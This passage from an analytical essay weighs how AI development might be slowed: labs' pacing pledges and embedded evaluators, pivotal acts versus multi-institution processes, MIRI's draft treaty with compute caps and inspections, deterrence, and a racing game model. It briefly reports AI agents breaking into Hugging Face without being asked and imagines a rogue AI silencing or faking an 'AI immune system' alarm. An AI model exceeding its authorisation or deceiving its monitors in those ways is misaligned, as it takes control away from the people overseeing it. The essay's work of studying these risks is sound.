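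Amodei believes in this kind of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits who had turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few did, he says, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that it works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to run two races at once, one of them towards superintelligence. He thinks this is not worth it if the safety practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate.

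### Did the inspectors arrive?

The promise about evaluators matters because any agreement on pace would need somebody to check that the labs were keeping it. In September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments.

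OpenAI took longer, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling a later, weaker pledge, made under a voluntary accord at the White House, and did not mention Altman's. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Anthropic, and he thinks both labs discovered how much intellectual property they wanted to hide.

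Evaluators also had to negotiate over what they could publish. Amodei had written that they should be free of editorial control, and OpenAI had said much the same. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

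The labs have reason to worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one company might carry its secrets to another. But an evaluator who finds that a lab is breaking an agreement on pace has to be able to tell the other labs. If the lab can delete the finding as a trade secret, its rivals will trust it no more than they did before the evaluator arrived. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, but this would also make it harder to compare the two labs.

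Staff who talk to evaluators may also be taking a risk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to the report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. OpenAI disputed this.

Evaluators have asked for more. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators that have no other significant business with the labs and that keep full editorial control. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. By December, evaluators were inside both companies, with more access than outsiders had a year earlier but less than the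 September promises had suggested. Nobody had yet asked them to enforce a limit on the pace of AI development, because the labs had not agreed on one.

### Two proposals on the same day

In October Altman went over three proposals for pacing AI with OpenAI's staff, all of which people in the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it was to pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how. On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a plan, within hours of each other. By early December no labs had announced a common pace.

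The two companies disagree mainly about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between labs, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and would let labs pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

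OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, which outsiders can't check.

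Anthropic announced two measures of its own at the same time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that under one of them, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry.

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *d* days delays progress by *d*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model doubled the speed, Anthropic's wait would delay progress by 7 days and the recommended one by 30 to 45. The delay is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement, which suits the wait's purpose of preventing a sudden runaway.

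Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude stand between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Anthropic's waits for those six generations would total at most twelve weeks. In September, Häggström had compared Amodei to a motorist in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. Anthropic calls the wait a small first step and an experiment, and Amodei says it may grow longer.

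The other measure is the best evidence of voluntary restraint in the record. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei says no actual or suspected incident prompted this, and that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

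Even this delay has other possible explanations. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledges they will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it had new investors to reassure and a new reason to look responsible while Congress considered regulation. Outsiders also have only the company's word that it would otherwise have started in November. And six weeks is short compared with the four to eight months by which open-weight models trail the leaders, so a lab could accept such a delay and still refuse to give up its lead. To gain even one of the extra years Amodei hoped for, Anthropic would need nearly nine such delays, and its closest rivals would have to slow down too.

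### Would they stop if everyone did?

The events of 2026 fit a stag hunt fairly well, but they don't confirm that the labs are in one, because nobody has offered the leaders a verified halt that includes all their rivals. None of the pauses involved a Chinese developer, and Washington and Beijing both reacted coldly to Amodei's September essay.

The leaders' writings give some idea of how they would respond. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. A halt in every country would address the first reason but not the other two. He seems to feel strongly about the benefits; his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

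OpenAI has made what sounds like a larger commitment in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the essay as saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. But Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. As with the 2018 charter, OpenAI would decide for itself when the promise applied. The essay identifies a practical obstacle to keeping it, which is that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

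Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined, and presumes that he would say no. If so, no guarantee about rivals would be enough to stop Anthropic, and anyone trying to persuade Amodei would have to change his estimate of the danger. If he would say yes, his main objection is that others would carry on, and inspectors and treaties could do a good deal to address that.

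## Could many institutions or governments do what one act was meant to do?

Several lab leaders now say the industry should slow down, but none of them can lawfully force a rival to do so. Governments can pass laws, send inspectors and close buildings without committing sabotage. Some people who think the labs' plans are bad have therefore looked for ways to divide the work of a pivotal act among many institutions or give it to states.

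Critch published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* twelve days after *AGI Ruin*. In it, he suggested dividing the change a pivotal act was meant to make among several states and companies, which he calls a pivotal process. He agrees with Yudkowsky that any single system strong enough to stop everyone else would be unsafe. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody must learn to align such a system, whereas Critch concluded that nobody should try to make the whole change with a single system or lab.

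### The AI immune system

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much harder to hack. It also includes a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters and another build them, while each government installs them on its own territory. Critch admits that the idea needs many more details, and he doesn't promise that humanity will manage the coordination. He thinks a process like this is safer than a single act because it can happen piece by piece, and easier because it doesn't alarm everyone as a lab planning to change the whole world would.

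Yudkowsky replied by asking Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how scary such things are, and that a proposal can sound less scary just because its author left it vague.

The demand for detail is fair, but a dictatorship is only one way to run such a system. If Germany puts emitters in Germany and Japan puts them in Japan, nobody has to rule the world. The coercion then falls on those who refuse. A government can already search and fine a company on its own soil, but a country that refuses to take part is a much harder problem, and Critch's sketch doesn't deal with it.

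Other readers asked whether the system could protect itself. One who knew hardware attacks in detail said that engineers can build machines that are effectively impossible to hack if the machines run fixed code, accept very little input and check each other's results. Another answered that a detector of rogue AIs can't be like that, because it must take in masses of data from unsafe computers and receive constant updates. An AI that got inside could silence the alarm or fake the signal confirming that an emitter had fired. The hardware expert also suspected that the emitters would really be missiles with explosive warheads. A false alarm would then launch a missile, which would have to cross a border if the suspect computer were in China or Russia.

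### Would many small shifts add up?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had objected to making pivotal acts taboo, also distrusted the claim that a process is safer than an act. He distinguished a project that is less likely to *cause* a disaster from one that is less likely to be *followed* by a disaster. For example, when American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests, they prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless somebody stopped it, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones. He welcomed friendly ways of slowing the whole field before AGI existed. But he thought that once a careful group had an AGI, every extra committee and partner would take up time the group couldn't spare. He also worried that a plan with many steps would make its flaws harder to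 spot.

His opponent, Jan Kulveit, was an alignment researcher who thought that talk of pivotal acts made people overlook gradual changes. Kulveit compared AI to a nuclear power plant. A heroic team of firefighters might save a plant in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from many layers of protection that stop one failure from causing another. He wanted people to look for "steering forces", such as profit, professional culture or useful theory, that would push developers in a safer direction. He expected some alignment work to become good business because aligned systems would perform better, though he didn't claim this would be enough.

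One of Kulveit's examples was a process with a good chance of making 20% of AI developers a year take safety seriously. Suppose a fifth of the developers who are still careless become careful each year. After ten years, about 11% remain careless. If the danger is proportional to the number of careless developers, it has fallen by almost 90%, but if a single careless developer can kill everyone, the improvement is much smaller and somebody still has to deal with the last few. So whether small shifts add up depends partly on whether the careful majority can contain the rest, which Christiano and Yudkowsky also disputed.

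Bensinger argued that even people who doubt that a pivotal act will be necessary should want others to be free to discuss it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one is necessary. A taboo on discussing it would reduce humanity's chance of survival in those cases, so it could be worthwhile only if it increased that chance in the other 90% by at least a ninth as much. Kulveit put the chance that a pivotal act is necessary at 2–5%, and at 2% a gain one forty-ninth as large as the loss would be enough. Bensinger proposed a bargain in which each side would encourage people to take the other's approach seriously while saying openly that that approach had only a 2–5% chance of being what saved the world.

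### Steep slopes and sudden steps

Kulveit thought the two of them disagreed mainly about continuity, which he explains in *continuity assumptions*. AI progress can be very fast and still be continuous. If it is continuous, there will be systems between the harmless and the deadly, including some that try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers can test for deception repeatedly and stop when the results get worse. If progress jumps suddenly from harmless to deadly systems, the last harmless system may give no useful warning about the first deadly one.

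Kulveit expects a gradual transition to make politics strange long before AI becomes strong enough to take over, so present-day politics may be a poor guide to what governments could do by then. He doesn't think a gradual transition guarantees safety, because people could align each AI system almost perfectly and still find themselves powerless in a world they no longer understood.

Bensinger thought that AGI was an invention, and that inventions go from not working to working. Nobody, he argued, expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot. He denied that he started from a general belief in sudden jumps. Kulveit suspected that such arguments came from a deeper mathematical taste, since people who expected jumps in one respect seemed to expect them in most others.

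The two also disagreed about how likely disaster was if nobody did anything unusual. Suppose a drastic act has a 20% chance of saving humanity and otherwise dooms it. Someone who thinks the present course offers a 5% chance of survival would see the act as an improvement, while someone who thinks it offers 60% would see it as a terrible idea. Bensinger accepted that pessimism can make gambling sensible, but he didn't regard a pivotal act as a gamble, and compared it to "a very specific key" for a very specific lock.

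The break-ins of 2026 fit Kulveit's picture better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough to do real damage but not to escape detection, and the labs changed their behaviour afterwards. Someone who expects a step change in capability can answer that the system that matters doesn't exist yet. But part of the case against waiting for governments was that there would be no warning, and there has now been one.

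### What gain-of-function research shows

Wentworth's best evidence against governments was their failure to ban gain-of-function research, which he considered an easier case than AI. Governments have done more than this suggests, restricting some of the research without banning all of it. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the United States stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of individual projects. Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. For research without federal money, he asked officials only for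 a strategy. No treaty forbids the research worldwide.

This history supports Wentworth on one point that matters greatly to pessimists, since the 2014 pause lasted about three years and affected only one government's funding, while the halt Yudkowsky thinks necessary would have to be worldwide and last much longer. But the history doesn't show that governments ignore danger when the victims would be easy to imagine. The US government acted after accidents, as the AI labs did in 2026.

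The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a ban on gain-of-function research would be harder to check than a ban on training leading AI models. A small team can do gain-of-function work in an ordinary-looking laboratory. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by one company, Nvidia. TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, so inspectors would know where to start. On the other hand, Wentworth was right that AI has far more money behind it. Virologists don't have the lobbying power of the world's richest companies, and continuing their work doesn't offer a government a military advantage over its rivals.

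Scientists have sometimes accepted restrictions without waiting for a government. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent for limits on AI research. But the biologists gave up only particular experiments, which is much easier than giving up a company's main goal.

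### How MIRI came to favour a treaty

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Earth was never going to shut down progress in computing, but in March 2023 he called for something close to that in *Time*. He hadn't signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought its proposal was too weak. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and lower the limit on training as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the states in the agreement should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

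The article's proposal is more moderate than "burn all GPUs" because states would act under a common rule and nobody would need an AGI to carry it out. But it is also more alarming, because Yudkowsky was now recommending the use of force, whereas he had offered the nanomachines only as an illustration.

In 2024 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, made policy and public communication its priority, to persuade the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI. It had spent most of its existence on technical alignment research, which its leaders now thought very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made the same case to the general public. In November MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, published a full draft agreement.

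MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a web page accompanying the book, says that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals. It describes the draft as a starting point for a world whose leaders have recognised the danger, and says that its authors aren't policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

MIRI's change of strategy is relevant to whether bad lab plans mean that a drastic act is needed. MIRI still has one of the lowest opinions of the labs' plans, but it now puts its main effort into persuading governments, which pessimists had said was hopeless.

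### What the draft treaty would require

The draft starts with the United States and China and invites other countries to join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else carry on, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore have to bring in the rest of the world by offering security and access to computing, and by imposing sanctions if the offers failed.

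MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the fifteen articles. The numbers in the table refer to calculations performed during training. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that was among the most advanced in 2023.

| Subject | What the countries would agree to |
|---|---|
| Training new models | Report runs above 10²² calculations and let inspectors monitor them; hold none above 10²⁴ |
| Further training of finished models | Hold no run above 10²³ calculations |
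| Existing chips | Move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility |
| New chips | Let a joint technical body track factories, sales and chip-making machines |
| Research | Ban or supervise work that would make general AI stronger or cheaper to train, or make cheating easier |
| Suspected cheating | Answer questions within five days and accept inspections at short notice |
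| Leaving the agreement | Give a year's notice and cooperate while the others make sure that the leaver can't build superintelligence |

The limit of 10²⁴ calculations is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on the same scale.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use, and training might achieve half of that. Sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²², the point at which a developer must report a run. So someone with an unregistered cluster could secretly do some training that inspectors ought to see, but would need years to do any that the agreement bans.

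That protection would disappear if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A job that needs sixteen H100s today would need about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so within about five years the job would fit on a single home computer. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research, but they think the alternative would be to monitor people's own computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

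The same trend is already making the draft less effective. In November 2025 its authors believed that it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once. A year later, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations should produce a model roughly as capable as one that took 3 × 10²⁴ then, not far short of DeepSeek-R1. The agreement lets its technical body lower the limits to compensate, and the body's director can do so for up to thirty days before the two governments have to approve. But with each year of delay, there are more chips to find and the limit that must be enforced is lower.

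### Could the two sides check on each other?

The United States and China will each assume that the other is hiding chips, so Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on chip owners to come forward. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. Inspectors would then need physical access, because methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chip's software. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run, so anyone who doubts a neutral agency could rely on their own country's inspectors.

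Research is much harder to check than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to progress. Governments could interview those people, keep track of their jobs and pay informants. This would probably expose a big secret project, but it might miss a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede. They also concede that their plan depends on AI continuing to need a great deal of computing power.

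Some specialists think treaties of this kind suit AI badly. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control doesn't fit AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. Arms control is harder to apply to chips than to missiles because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software. To avoid this difficulty, MIRI's draft would limit how much training anyone may do, whatever the purpose, but inspectors would still have to work out what the chips in a monitored building were doing.

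Nobody has tested these arrangements between two rival powers. The closest trial was inside the American labs, where outside evaluators and companies in the same country spent months arguing about access and publication. Governments would have more power to demand access, but they would also have more secrets to protect.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, would rely on threats between states. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might dominate all the others, so its rivals would have a reason to wreck the project first. Knowing this, each state would hold back. An AI-written summary on Longterm Wiki describes responses that escalate from espionage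 to strikes on data centres. Supporters say that MAIM mostly describes the situation states are already in and could support later agreements on verification.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would retaliate. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a state relying on MAIM has to notice from outside that a rival's training run is about to produce something decisive, and act before it does. It also has to make clear in advance what it won't tolerate, although nobody knows which run will be dangerous. According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and IAPS, another research institute, have raised these problems and the risk that sabotage would escalate into war.

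MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that deterrence works only on people who fear the consequences. Some powerful people may believe so strongly in the wealth and power a superintelligence would bring that no threat will stop them. The essay also argues that keeping AI away from terrorists, another part of the strategy, becomes very difficult if the superpowers themselves keep advancing it. Its own model is a military alliance between enemies against a common threat, such as the one China's Nationalists and Communists formed against Japan.

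That comparison shows that rivals can cooperate, but it gives less reason to expect them to do so for long. The essay lists seven alliances, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the coalition against Islamic State. The longest lasted ten years, and MIRI's proposed halt might have to last for decades. In most of the seven cases an enemy army was already advancing, whereas many people who run AI companies think the threat from AI is imaginary.

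### Is a treaty backed by force a drastic act?

If the United States and China sign the draft willingly, their agreement is a softer means in the same sense as a contract between two labs. Each country would then hold its own companies to the agreement through ordinary law enforcement, which is neither soft nor drastic.

The answer is different for a country that refuses to join. Article XII of the draft lets members respond to credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. They would start with measures such as trade restrictions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. A strike would stop another project by force and without its consent, so it would be a drastic act if the halt lasted. Threatening a strike would count too, and a country that signs because it fears being bombed hasn't joined willingly in any ordinary sense.

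MAIM relies on such threats from the start, whereas the treaty keeps them as a last resort. Under the draft, members would have to exhaust the alternatives before using force, except in an emergency. They would also have to explain themselves publicly, limit the damage and stop once the dangerous work stopped. The agreement's Executive Council would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously, so a finding against an American strike would presumably need America's vote. This makes the review a much weaker check on the two strongest members than on the others.

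Even so, a strike under the treaty requires aircraft or hackers, which states already have. Unlike the pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*, it doesn't require AGI, so nobody has to solve alignment first, which matters to pessimists in particular. This makes the feasibility premise much easier to satisfy, although the premise about harm becomes harder to satisfy if the target belongs to a nuclear power.

A treaty could also give governments too much power, since they would have lists of researchers and control over the world's largest computers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse this power, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would be accepting surveillance for no benefit.

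### What governments were willing to do in 2026

In July 2026 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their proposal in the proceedings of an AI safety conference, still saying that the political will for it did not exist. There was more activity in Washington and Beijing over the next few months, but none of it came close to a halt.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House under which the companies would check themselves, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and does not limit what the companies may build. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

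Trump had been somewhat more forthcoming with China. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement is more modest than that name suggests. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence" instead, and the Chinese statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. In each, the governments agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

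Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more details on 10 November, before another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen. He expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they must cooperate to avoid a misunderstanding while continuing to compete. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that at the September meeting Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Trump reasoned like a player who won't pause while a rival might race, but he was also declining to explore whether the rival would stop.

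MIRI imagines governments adopting its agreement in stages. The two countries would start by jointly promising not to use AI to attack essential infrastructure, and each would keep track of its own chips and research. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about powerful systems, and give advance notice of big training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, and the exchange of testing methods is at least similar to the steps in that stage. Advance notice of training runs would be a harder test of willingness, because each government would have to tell its main competitor something it would rather keep secret.

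## Would planning or attempting a drastic act make things worse?

Talks between governments are slow and may fail, so some people would like a careful lab to support the talks while keeping a drastic act in reserve. Critch's main complaint in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* is that having such a plan would create serious problems for the lab, starting years before it had an AGI to carry the plan out.

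Critch has four kinds of act in mind: hacking competitors, destroying their hardware, running AI-generated media campaigns to get them closed down, and threatening them until they close. Campaigning for a law that closes a lab is normally a softer method, but Critch counts mass-produced AI campaigns as forcible because they would violate the norms of public communication.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

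Critch argues that a lab planning to attack its competitors needs staff who share, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to collaborate in good faith, so other institutions stop wanting to work with them. As the lab grows, colleagues know each other less well, and people move between it and other organisations. Colleagues may suspect that a newcomer who sounds like an outsider would abandon the plan. If the team does get a powerful technology, Critch argues, people who have waited years for one decisive moment will want to use it before a competitor can shut them down.

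*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* points out that a chief executive who hires people willing to break into other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against him. Critch, borrowing a word from Wentworth, says such a lab would need developers who think like "villains". A developer who believes that a bad plan justifies sabotage may later decide that her own lab's plan is bad and sabotage it.

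This can't be inevitable, since armies and intelligence services employ thousands of people who are prepared to attack foreign computers, and few of them turn on their employers. But most of those people accept the laws and chain of command they work under. A lab planning a drastic act would be asking its staff to disregard that kind of authority.

News of the plan would also reach rivals, if only because staff change jobs. Critch expects rivals to fear being physically hurt if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. They would also fear losing any say over the future and the chance to try their own ideas about alignment. Their obvious response would be to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own, which would mean taking more risks and spending less time on safety.

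A lab could try to keep the plan secret, but that is harder now that outside evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Hiding such a plan from them would destroy the trust that any agreement on pace needs. Suspicion would also make accidents more dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to. If other companies had believed OpenAI meant to sabotage its competitors, they might have taken the break-in for the start of an attack. One question in the papers from Perry World House is whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A known plan for sabotage would make that ambiguous period worse.

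All of this is prediction, as Critch says. In 2022 he thought none of the successful labs held the pivotal-act philosophy, so nobody has seen what happens to a lab that holds it. The labs have raced hard without announcing any plan to attack each other. A drastic plan would therefore add to a race that already has other causes, and Critch doesn't estimate how much it would add.

### Emergency powers, but not for a lab

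Critch would still like humanity to have emergency tools for shutting down a runaway AGI, as long as AGI labs aren't the ones planning to build them. Someone can want this power to exist without wanting a lab to hold it over its competitors. Critch prefers tools that disable hardware to explosives or brainwashing campaigns, because disabling hardware does less incidental damage.

The rivalry is only part of his reason. A lab that asks its AGI to carry out the shutdown, or even to recommend how, has to trust that the AGI isn't deceiving it. An inspector with ordinary legal powers doesn't face that problem, and neither does a state enforcing a treaty, although other states may find its powers just as frightening.

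A LessWrong commenter made a related distinction between saying that humanity needs a pivotal act and recommending one to frontier labs. Pivotal acts require a great deal of good judgment, and the commenter thought the people advancing AI capabilities had mostly shown bad judgment by doing that work at all. This is a problem for anyone who argues from how bad the labs' plans are, because the organisations best placed to carry out the act are the ones they have just criticised. Another reader thought that urging such acts on labs that one has little influence over might do harm and probably wouldn't lead to anything useful.

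### Why a credible plan could make rivals race

*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the worry about racing as a simple game between two equally capable labs. Each lab chooses whether to race or pause, and any AGI it builds has some chance of causing a catastrophe. The post compares two situations. In one, whichever lab builds a safe AGI first immediately takes control of all other AI development, so humanity runs the risk only once. In the other, neither lab can take control, so humanity runs the risk twice if both race.

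In this invented example, a lab values its own safe victory at 10, its rival's at 8, a catastrophe at −100 and a world without AGI at 0. Each AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows each outcome's average value to the lab making the choice.

| What the labs do | If the first safe AGI takes control | If nobody can take control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This lab races and the rival pauses | −12 | −12 |
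| This lab pauses and the rival races | −13.6 | −13.6 |
| Both race | −12.8 | −30.2 |

If both labs race and the winner takes control, there is an 80% chance of a safe victory, worth 9 on average because either lab may win, and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The expected value is 7.2 − 20, or −12.8. If neither lab can take control, avoiding catastrophe requires both AGIs to be safe. The chance of that is only 64%, so the expected value falls to −30.2.

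If its rival pauses, a lab does better to pause too, whether or not the winner of a race would take control. If the rival races and nobody can take control, the lab should still pause, because a second AGI would add a second risk. But if the winner would take control, a second racer adds no danger, and the lab may as well try to win. Once both labs are racing, neither gains by pausing alone, however slightly each prefers its own victory and however likely a catastrophe is. With these numbers, the prospect of a successful pivotal act turns a game in which both labs would pause into one in which both might race.

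In the same model, the act helps if both labs will race whatever happens, because control by the winner reduces the chance of catastrophe from 36% to 20%. So a credible plan does harm only if labs that would otherwise have paused join the race because of it. The model keeps the danger of each AGI fixed, but Critch expects frightened labs to be less careful, which would raise the 20%.

The post used a computer program for its algebra and warns that the results were not checked carefully. One of them is wrong. The post claims that if the winner takes control, a mutual pause can never survive even a small chance that the other side will race by mistake. In that column of the table, though, pausing remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 94%.

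The pause becomes fragile if the labs fear each other. Suppose a lab expects its rival to wreck its machines and then dictate terms to everybody, and so values the rival's safe victory at −50 instead of 8. The lab should then race if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one in three. This situation is much closer to what Critch describes, and it depends more on what the lab expects to happen if it loses than on how much it wants to win.

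### Five labs and one mistake

A lab that doesn't want to frighten anybody could still be wrong about whether a drastic act would help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which several people could each do something that affects everybody, and each goes ahead if their own estimate of its value is positive. Some estimates will be too high, and it takes only one person to act. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few could do little harm.

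Suppose five labs all want what is best for everyone, and each could carry out a drastic act that would in fact be harmful. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty labs, that chance rises to 88%.

Real labs' mistakes would be correlated. If all five relied on the same misleading safety test, they would make the same mistake together, and the chance of a harmful act would be 10% instead of 41%. But none of the five could then warn the others.

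One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples resembles the reasoning about rival labs. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use a bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he should have kept quiet.

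AGI labs would also be targeting each other, and each could justify this by arguing that its rivals' plans are bad. A lab can say that its own plan really is better, but its rivals will say the same.

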